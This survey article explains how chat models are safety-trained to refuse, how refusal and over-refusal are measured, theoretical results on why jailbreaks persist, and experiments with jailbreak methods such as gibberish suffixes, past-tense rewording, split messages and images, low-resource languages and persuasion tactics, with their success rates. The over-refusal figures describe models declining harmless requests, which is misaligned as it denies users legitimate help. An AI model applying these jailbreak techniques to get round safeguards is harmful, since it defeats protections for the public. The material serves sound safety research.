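# Safety training of chat models and its known weaknesses: new jailbreaks, uncovered kinds of harm and uneven protection across languages

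## How chat models are taught to refuse, and how refusal is measured

A chat model is a large language model that replies to messages in conversation, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Safety training, also called safety alignment, is fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers throughout the industry rely on safety training, and current models usually refuse plain requests for help with something dangerous.

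Researchers have documented three weaknesses in this training. New phrasings of a forbidden request get past it, it covers some kinds of harm poorly, and it protects speakers of some languages much less than speakers of others.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should stop. The input might wrap the request in a story, translate it, or attach a string of characters that looks like nonsense. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. It worries developers more than a one-off trick because whoever finds it can keep using it. A low-resource language, such as Yoruba or Zulu, is one with little text in the training data. Such a language can still have many speakers; Yoruba, for example, has tens of millions. A guardrail is a separate model or filter that checks the chat model's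 inputs or outputs.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

A chat model begins as a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It can plausibly continue almost any document, but it has no settled habit of helping or refusing. Given a question, it may produce an answer or just more questions, and if the training text explained how to make a poison, the model can probably explain it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the usual order of work. Pretraining comes first and uses text from the internet, other datasets and text that other models generated. Post-training follows and is meant to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits a document of values that the company calls a constitution.

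Post-training for safety starts from a written policy that sorts harm into risk categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Anthropic tests its models in 16 such categories. Because developers train and test by category, a kind of harm that nobody listed is likely to get few training examples and few test questions.

The boundaries of a category are hard to draw. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 test requests that another team had written to violate company policies in 16 categories. Of the ten requests under political activities, they found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were allowed. One request under adult content was only for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. In some categories, models had answered 80% to 94% of the requests without a jailbreak,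 which probably reflects the requests more than the models.

After writing a policy, the developer collects example refusals. People, or other models, write harmful requests and pair each one with the reply the developer wants. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes safety alignment as training on such pairs. If x is the request and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the desired reply, training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the sum of log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1). This is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to new text, so the model learns refusal like any other pattern, from the examples the developer supplied.

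Preference training comes next. An example shows the model one good reply, while a comparison also shows it what is worse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusal across many models, names two methods that have made models much more robust to harmful requests. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues set out for language models in 2022. The chat model writes several replies to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving every reply a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

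P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The chat model then writes many new replies, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from the previous step. Where raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals score higher.

The other method is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in the same year. A model does much of the raters' work by criticising and rewriting its own replies according to a list of written principles, and it is then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compares pairs of replies using the same principles, and its choices are used to train the reward model. This saves human labour and puts the standard in writing, but Anthropic still engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and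 adversarial testing.

Some more recent training aims for safe replies rather than refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns to reason over the text of the policy before it replies, an idea OpenAI had earlier developed as deliberative alignment. OpenAI then trains it with a reward that rises with helpfulness and falls with the severity of any unsafe content. The reward depends on what the reply contains, whereas older training taught the model to sort requests into allowed and forbidden. Someone who asks a question with both innocent and dangerous uses may get a general explanation without the steps needed to act on it. In OpenAI's own comparison with its earlier model o3, this method improved safety on such dual-use requests and made the remaining failures less severe. Developers also train directly against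 jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models write adversarial prompts for training, and half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that did not contribute to the training data.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test made up only of harmful requests, but it would be useless. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it usually happens when the request superficially resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program.

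Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to the training data. A harmful request contains much ordinary wording as well as the wording that makes it harmful, and fine-tuning teaches the model to associate both with refusal. They call the cues that set off a refusal "refusal triggers". The model then also refuses harmless requests that contain enough of the ordinary triggers. On this account, more training of the same sort can make over-refusal worse.

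Researchers test separately for over-refusal, in which a model declines safe requests. The XSTest benchmark has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. Refusals also differ in degree. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer, through a partial answer that offers a safe alternative, to a reply that scolds the user and declines even safe, related requests.

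Product tests measure both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless requests. The increase in over-refusal can be small, as the company's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show. Without a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt used on claude.ai, harmless replies to harmful requests rose to 99.53% and refusals of harmless requests to 0.34%. Better training can also reduce both errors at once, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra compared with its two predecessors.

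Guardrails also block some harmless requests. A harmless request blocked by any safeguard is a false positive. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August 2026 Anthropic had found enough false positives in biology to cut the model's blocks in that field by about 85%.

### Attack success rate and its errors

The standard measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. For n requests it is

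attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n,

where J is 1 if a judge labels the answer to that request as harmful compliance and 0 if not. The judge may be a person or a list of refusal phrases to search for, but it is now most often a judge model, a language model with instructions for labelling answers.

The formula doesn't specify how many tries an attacker gets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists several conventions: some studies average over all attempts, some count a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, and some count it as broken if any of several variants of an attack succeeds. These conventions can give very different results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success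 in 90 tries is about 60%.

Repeating a harmful request can eventually get a harmful answer from a real model, because safety training makes such answers improbable without removing the knowledge behind them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). With one answer per request and no jailbreak, none of their three judges found a harmful answer. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, with the same wording and an ordinary randomness setting, half of the requests got at least one answer judged harmful, even under the strictest judging instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 160 requests and a much higher randomness setting. Fifty plain repeats gave a success rate of 83%, close to the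 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although the two studies used different judges. A new jailbreak that needs fifty tries should therefore be called effective only if it does better than fifty plain repeats.

An attack's measured success rate can also depend heavily on the judge. The crudest judges count every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but an answer can lack such a phrase and still not help. For this reason, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports refusal and harm as separate labels. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and tried them on three small open-weight models. Phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a judge model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was gave 2.7%.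 When they read 50 of the final answers from one of the models, 31 were translations of the request back into English. Nobody has checked that judge model against human labels, so 2.7% may be too low, but 96.0% is clearly wrong as a measure of harm.

Even a good judge distorts the rate, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Let t be the true share of harmful answers, c the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

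measured rate = c × t + f × (1 − t).

Suppose 5% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are harmful and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags an average of 47.5 of the 950 harmless ones. The measured rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the answers counted as successes are harmless. Repeated sampling makes this worse. If the judge's errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 99.4% of the time.

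The bias changes direction as the true rate rises. From the general formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, it follows that this judge overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it; a true 80% would come out as 73%. Lee and colleagues also give the correction, which turns the equation round:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f).

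Here that is (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives back the 5%. The values of c and f have to come from a sample of answers that people have labelled.

The values also have to fit the model and the attack under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both give harmful answers half of the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, one system scores 46% and the other 60%. An audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this problem is common. People labelled 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given to harmful requests, most of them under attack, and four widely used judges did on average only slightly better than chance. Accuracy over a whole test would be higher, because the sample contained only answers that another judge had already flagged and so left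 out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But an attack success rate counts only flagged answers. In one comparison, an attack that tries many slightly altered copies of a request looked like the strongest of those tested, but was the weakest after correction for false alarms.

A strict definition of harm can also raise the rate. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively. When Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but then described how to make an injection safer, Anthropic counted the reply against it. The choice of test requests also affects the rate. OpenAI builds its tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Both companies run these tests without the guardrails used in production, so the results describe only the model itself.

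Attack success rates are only one kind of evidence about safety training. A theoretical argument can establish that gaps must exist under stated assumptions, but not how often anyone will find one. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of wording, type of harm or language, but only for the models and requests tested, and only as accurately as their judge allows. Studying a model's internals can show what drives a refusal, though outside researchers can do this only on open-weight models. Tests of guardrail models measure how much harm they catch and how many false positives they produce on a fixed set of messages, but real attackers can send different ones. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, can prove that a deployed system has a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are. Records of real misuse omit cases that nobody noticed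 or published.

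## Theoretical arguments that safety training leaves gaps

Theory can partly explain why a model may refuse a plain request but answer a reworded one. It can also suggest whether a larger model or more of the same training would help.

### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still use to explain jailbreaks. One is competing objectives. A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals usually agree. But a user can word a harmful request so that refusing it would also mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable given the text so far. The model may then comply. In one of their controlled tests on GPT-4, a technique of this kind got harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests, while a version with the same form but no conflict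 got 6%.

The training objective contains the same conflict. RLHF rewards replies that raters prefer and penalizes drift from the earlier model. In its usual form, training maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(new model, earlier model),

where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

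(earlier model's probability of that reply) × e^(reward / λ).

A finite reward can therefore make a harmful reply rare but not impossible. If a harmful answer scores 10 points below a refusal and λ is 1, training cuts its odds relative to the refusal by a factor of about 22,000. Wei and colleagues add that OpenAI's published version of the objective has a further term for predicting pretraining text, so safety competes with pretraining even during safety training. They predict that scale alone will not remove this conflict, because a bigger model trained on the same objective still has it.

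*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this point more precise by deriving the highest average reward that any method can reach at a given KL distance from the earlier model. On a safety dataset, the very simple method of sampling several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to that limit. A cleverer algorithm would therefore gain little there without moving the model further from the earlier one. However, the limit concerns average reward, and a model with an excellent average can still fail badly on a few unusual requests. Newer objectives may also reduce the conflict. OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 rewards a helpful answer that leaves out the dangerous part, so the model has an option besides refusing and complying.

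The other cause is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model learns rare languages, codes and file formats from pretraining, but most examples of refusal are in ordinary prose. The model can then understand and carry out a harmful request in an unusual form because its safety training didn't teach it to refuse requests in that form.

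On this argument, bigger models should be harder to protect, because safety training has to cover each new ability. Wei and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2023 on harmful requests written in a standard text encoding. The smaller model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear and 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them, and 34% of its replies were harmful. But GPT-4 did better against role-play. One popular role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4, and another succeeded on 97% and 50%. The two models differed in safety training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. The results are consistent with developers closing known gaps while new abilities open others. Wei and colleagues use them to argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should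 be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Both causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models they tested, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for failure as still poorly understood. It refines the two causes according to which domains of language each stage of training covered. The two causes may also explain too much, since almost any successful jailbreak fits one of them afterwards. A prediction made in advance is a better test. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicts that techniques a model withstands one at a time should sometimes succeed in combination, because the combination differs more from anything in the safety training.

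*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) takes a geometric approach, treating the input as continuously variable and looking for directions of change that move the model from refusing to answering. In its experiments, adding tokens to a request could expose such directions. An older theorem gives a formula for how much added text an attacker needs.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that keeps a positive probability after training. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers,

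P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P is the model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem needs α to be above zero. It also needs the bad component to stay bad: whatever the prompt, its average score must not rise above some negative number γ. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable. For text of any length from the bad component, the average of log(P₋(next sentence) / P₊(next sentence)) must exceed some positive number β. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of length

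(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences

after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural ones.

Bayes' rule explains why. The model's next sentence depends on which component probably produced the text so far, and the odds in favour of the bad one are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt).

Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by about e^β. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1, so that each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. After 14 sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of about 1.2 million and are slightly better than even. After 19, the factor is about 178 million, and the bad component has more than 99% of the weight.

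| Starting weight of the bad component | Factor per sentence | Sentences to reach even odds | Sentences to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | e | 14 | 19 |
| One in a billion | e | 21 | 26 |
| One in a million | e² | 7 | 10 |

If training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, this attacker needs only seven more sentences. Other safeguards also lengthen the prompt the attacker needs, but they don't guarantee that the attack will fail. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, or about five in the example when n is 100. Under some extra assumptions, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals count as evidence for the good component, and the attacker has to outweigh them.

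How much the theorem matters for real models depends on its assumptions. The mixture assumption is easy to satisfy, because any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part. A positive weight is also hard to avoid, since a standard language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. Distinguishability is the more demanding assumption. Suppose the first sentence of a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by e, the next by e^(1/2), the next by e^(1/4) and so on. The total factor then never exceeds e², about 7.4, so a weight of one in a million never rises above about 7.4 in a million, however long the prompt. Safety training might produce something like this if it included many conversations in which the user supplies page after page of harmful text and the assistant still refuses. The good component would then predict such pages almost as well as the bad one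 does, so further pages would barely change the odds. Wolf and colleagues extend their proof to cases where the difference between the components shrinks slowly with length, but the proof doesn't hold when it shrinks as fast as in this example.

The assumption that prompts can be any length weakens the argument less than it seems to. The authors accept that a length limit could in theory act as a guardrail, but current models can take whole books as input, and a limit of 15 sentences would rule out much ordinary use.

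A harder problem for an attacker is that the proof builds its prompt by sampling from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Across the behaviours they tried, they estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. For one behaviour, the estimates implied a prompt of about three sentences, and the original chat model started to misbehave at about that length. A system prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence. But the behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which developers probably train against less heavily than against helping with weapons. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and one rude sentence is much easier to get than several pages of correct technical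 instructions.

In the same experiments, β was unexpectedly about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would partly undo its benefit. If training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a million, log(1/α) would double, but if β also rose fivefold, an attacker would need a prompt only 40% as long to reach even odds.

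Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the mixture idea more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models on artificial text from five known sources, fine-tuned them to favour one, and measured how readily examples in the prompt brought back the other four. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the weight the models initially gave each source and left their knowledge of each source intact. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version gave harmful behaviour a lower initial weight than the base version did, but enough examples in the prompt still restored the behaviour. This agrees with other evidence that safety training is shallow.

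Two findings by Arora and colleagues are reasons not to treat the theorem as a law that real models must obey. First, the small models did lose the unwanted behaviour with enough fine-tuning, though larger ones needed more, so real chat models may be weak partly because safety training uses so little computing power compared with pretraining. Second, curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about as well as the Bayesian ones. The researchers therefore do not claim to have proved that language models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

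### Trying again and again

An attacker without a clever prompt can repeat the same attempt. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.1%, an attacker has an even chance after 693 tries and a 95% chance after 3,000. For small p, reaching 95% takes about 3/p tries, so if training makes success ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many tries. The same improvement can help much less against a well-chosen prompt. Under the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, cutting α to a tenth means the attacker needs only 2.3 more sentences when β is 1.

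Real tries are not independent. With the randomness setting at zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a thousand repeats are little more likely to succeed than one. Even with randomness, requests differ in difficulty, and a run of failures suggests that the request is a hard one. Suppose one request in ten succeeds on 1% of tries and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 0.1% per try, but 3,000 tries break only 10% of the requests, while the formula with p = 0.1% gives 95%. Differences in difficulty always lower the success rate below the formula's figure, because the formula rises less steeply as p grows. Attackers will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from failures, and worse if the company closes their accounts.

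Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined both effects in data on repeated attacks with 159 harmful requests against models such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For any single request the formula held well. The average over all requests rose much more slowly and roughly followed

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b),

with constants a and b that depend on the model. Once the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. If b were 0.5, the attacker would need four times as many tries to halve that share. A few requests with extremely low chances of success cause the slowdown, and Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this curve appears only when the number of such requests follows a particular pattern near p = 0. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. Every request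 eventually succeeded against it, so there were no very hard ones left to slow the average, and its success rate rose faster than the curve.

Researchers can therefore estimate the risk from many tries without making them all. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a distribution of difficulty to 100 samples and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They warn that a model can look robust in an ordinary test but fail quickly when requests are repeated many times. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the shape of the curve. He separates each request's fixed difficulty from the chance variation between tries and finds that the exponent b drifts as tries accumulate.

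Rare failures matter even if nobody repeats a request on purpose. A test with a few thousand requests will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million requests, but a product that answers a million requests will probably produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates such risks by taking the ten test requests most likely to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolating their trend to larger numbers of requests. Because so few requests determine the forecast, a different test set can change it noticeably.

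### Limits on filters

Developers can also put a guardrail around the model to catch what safety training misses. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this has limits too. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some language model is vulnerable to a set of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that certain computations take a minimum amount of time even for someone with many computers.

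The result formalizes part of the argument for safety-capability parity. Its central condition, that the filter is much weaker than the model, also holds in current practice. Ball and colleagues point out in the later version of their work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), that Llama Guard 4, a guardrail from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models. A filter as large as the model would add a lot of delay and cost.

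The theorem establishes only that some vulnerable model exists, and in 2025 Ball and colleagues conceded that the model in their proof "may exhibit contrived behavior". They reply, first, that flaws in cryptographic systems have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, as in 2016, when an attacker took more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum contract. Second, they argue that a regulator who requires a filter but can't inspect the model needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample rules out any general guarantee. The second reply is convincing for a regulator in that position, but less so for a company that builds both the filter and the model, since that company needs a filter only for its own product.

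The theorem doesn't cover filters about as powerful as the model or filters that can read the model's internal activations, and it doesn't establish that any particular commercial model behaves as the proof requires. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by describing the result as applying to every filter-based system and to future technology.

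Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters on the model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies where harm is hard to judge from the text, as in their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. They note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize, so the theorem doesn't cover a plainly written recipe for a poison.

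They conclude that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability. That may be true if the goal is to guarantee safety against every possible attack, but a developer who only wants to make attacks slow, expensive and easy to notice might need far fewer resources.

### What the proofs leave open about cost

None of the results above estimates the least work an attacker must do to jailbreak a chat model, though such estimates exist for encryption methods. Wolf and colleagues give a length at which a successful prompt must exist, and Ball and colleagues prove that undetectable prompts exist for some model. Neither result establishes how much time or money an attacker would need to find one.

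A short prompt can be very hard to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, too many to search one by one. Wolf and colleagues' method avoids that search but needs a badly behaved copy of a similar model. An attacker who has such a copy can already get harmful answers from it, so the method helps only if the resulting prompts also work on a more capable model that the attacker can't alter.

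The formula omits the practical difficulties of repeated attempts. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.1% and a company closes an account after 30 suspicious requests. One account then gives the attacker about a 3% chance of success, and reaching 95% takes about 100 accounts. The attacker also has to recognize the useful answer among thousands of others, which is difficult for someone who needed the model's expertise. A universal jailbreak changes this calculation because the attacker has to find it only once. Only measurements on deployed systems can show how much time and money an attack actually takes.

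## Experiments that reword a refused request

To test how much wording affects refusals, researchers take harmful requests that a model refuses, rewrite each one in a new form and count how many the model still refuses. Both versions ask for the same harmful content, so any rise in harmful answers must come from the new form, provided that both get the same number of tries and the same judge.

Attackers reword a refused request in several ways. In role-play, they ask the model to answer as a character or inside a story. To persuade the model, they add social pressure, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. They can also use an unusual encoding, disguising the request as a cipher, a picture of text or a passage in a low-resource language. Some add a machine-optimized suffix, a string of tokens that an algorithm selects because it makes refusal less likely. The suffix is often gibberish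 to a person. Others hide the request in a very long prompt or spread it over several turns of conversation, so that no single message looks alarming. The smallest change is to put the request in the past tense instead of the present.

### Suffixes and the past tense

People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand, and a prompt that worked on one model often failed on another. In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the work with an algorithm that uses a model's parameters to choose the tokens of a suffix added to the request. The suffixes also worked on other models, as Mukhopadhyay (2026) recounts in *PAST2HARM*. Keeping a model's parameters secret prevents this search on that model, but an attacker can run the search on an open-weight model and try the result on a commercial one. Because the suffixes are gibberish, a simple filter can flag them as improbable text.

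*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn harmful requests into questions about how people used to do the same thing. Direct requests to GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time, but with 20 past-tense rewordings of each request the success rate reached 88%. The extra tries explain only a small part of the rise, since 20 independent repeats of each direct request, at 1% per try, would succeed for at most about 18% of requests. Future-tense versions worked less well, which suggests that models treat questions about history as more innocent than hypothetical ones. The version published at a conference in 2025 covered ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models, and found that past-tense rewording was often enough to get past their refusals.

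Later models handle known attacks better. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o. But rewording a request in the past tense still works on some newer products. In 2026, Mukhopadhyay tried it on three image generators, two of them recent commercial ones, and a single rewording succeeded about 34% of the time on average.

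### Splitting a request over messages and images

Changing a question from the present tense to the past arguably changes its meaning slightly. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, kept the meaning fixed more strictly by changing only the structure of the input, such as whether the same words arrive in one message or several. They call a system safe under such a change if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to the other. They also chose attacks that people can understand and that work on several models and many different requests, because they expect these to be easier to fix than jailbreaks in general.

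The text experiments tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with 4,136 harmful instructions. Each instruction had three versions, which asked for the answer in a cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil. Each version appeared both as a single message and as a series of messages, making 24,816 prompts in all. On average, 21.0% of the single-message attacks and 24.1% of the multi-message attacks succeeded.

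Those averages are close, but split and single-message prompts often succeeded with different attacks. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only as a single message. Splitting could also make attacks less successful. When the prompt asked GPT-4 for an answer in Welsh, 58% of the single messages succeeded but only 4% of the split ones.

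Images produced larger differences. Broomfield and colleagues wrote another 500 harmful instructions and presented them as plain text, as one image of the text and as several images that each contained part of it. The attack success rates for the English versions, without any cipher or colouring, were as follows.

| Model | Plain text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
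| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered almost none of the requests when they were given as text or as single images, but it answered a quarter of them when they were split into pieces. Gemini 1.5 Flash had its worst result with single images. The models don't rank in the same order in all three columns, so a good score on one form of request is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

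These rates need careful interpretation. Broomfield and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the judge scored the answer above zero, however little it helped. The models are also all old now. A low success rate can mean that a model refuses the format rather than the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, also refused 69% of harmless requests in similar picture formats.

The same team tried a remedy in which a model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction and the chat model responds to that version. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal; if not, the chat model answers the original input. Against the two image attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used product from Nvidia, cut the success rate to a similar 7% but blocked 42% of the harmless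 requests. GPT-4o did its own rewriting in this test, so it could both work out what the disguised requests meant and refuse them in plain English, but it didn't reliably do both at once without the added step. The remedy can't help with requests that the model would answer in plain English anyway, and it adds computation to every message.

### Ordinary persuasion

An attacker can try flattery or other forms of persuasion without knowing anything about ciphers or algorithms. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context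 without the persuasive element. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Persuasive element | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has just met an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
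| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family member asks | 23% | 45% |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The matched controls make this stronger evidence than a list of successful jailbreaks, because they rule out longer prompts or a fictional setting as the explanation.

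However, compliance in the control groups ranged from 19% to 57%, a much wider spread than the average effect of persuasion. In the published example for commitment, the control is just the question, and the model complied 47% of the time. Asking plainly would therefore have worked better than using the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The setting around a request, such as a student's chemistry problem or a message from one program to another, seems to affect the answer at least as much as the persuasion does. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, since the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

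The effect was smaller than in the preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), where persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. That study used an older model without a reasoning step and included a much milder request, to insult the user. The newer models sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up", but they were still susceptible to persuasion.

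Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so their results concern borderline requests. Persuasion may do much less against a firm refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this. The door-in-the-face tactic is to make a large request that will probably be refused, then a smaller one. It produced no significant gain in compliance on public benchmark requests that the models had refused; the largest gain was 4 percentage points, for GPT-5 mini. In a separate test on six models, the tactic raised compliance by 20.5 points when the model only had to state a verdict that nobody could misuse, but lowered it by 11.7 points when the answer would have been practically usable. That test used one answer per condition, so the direction of the difference is more reliable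 than its size.

### What better training gains

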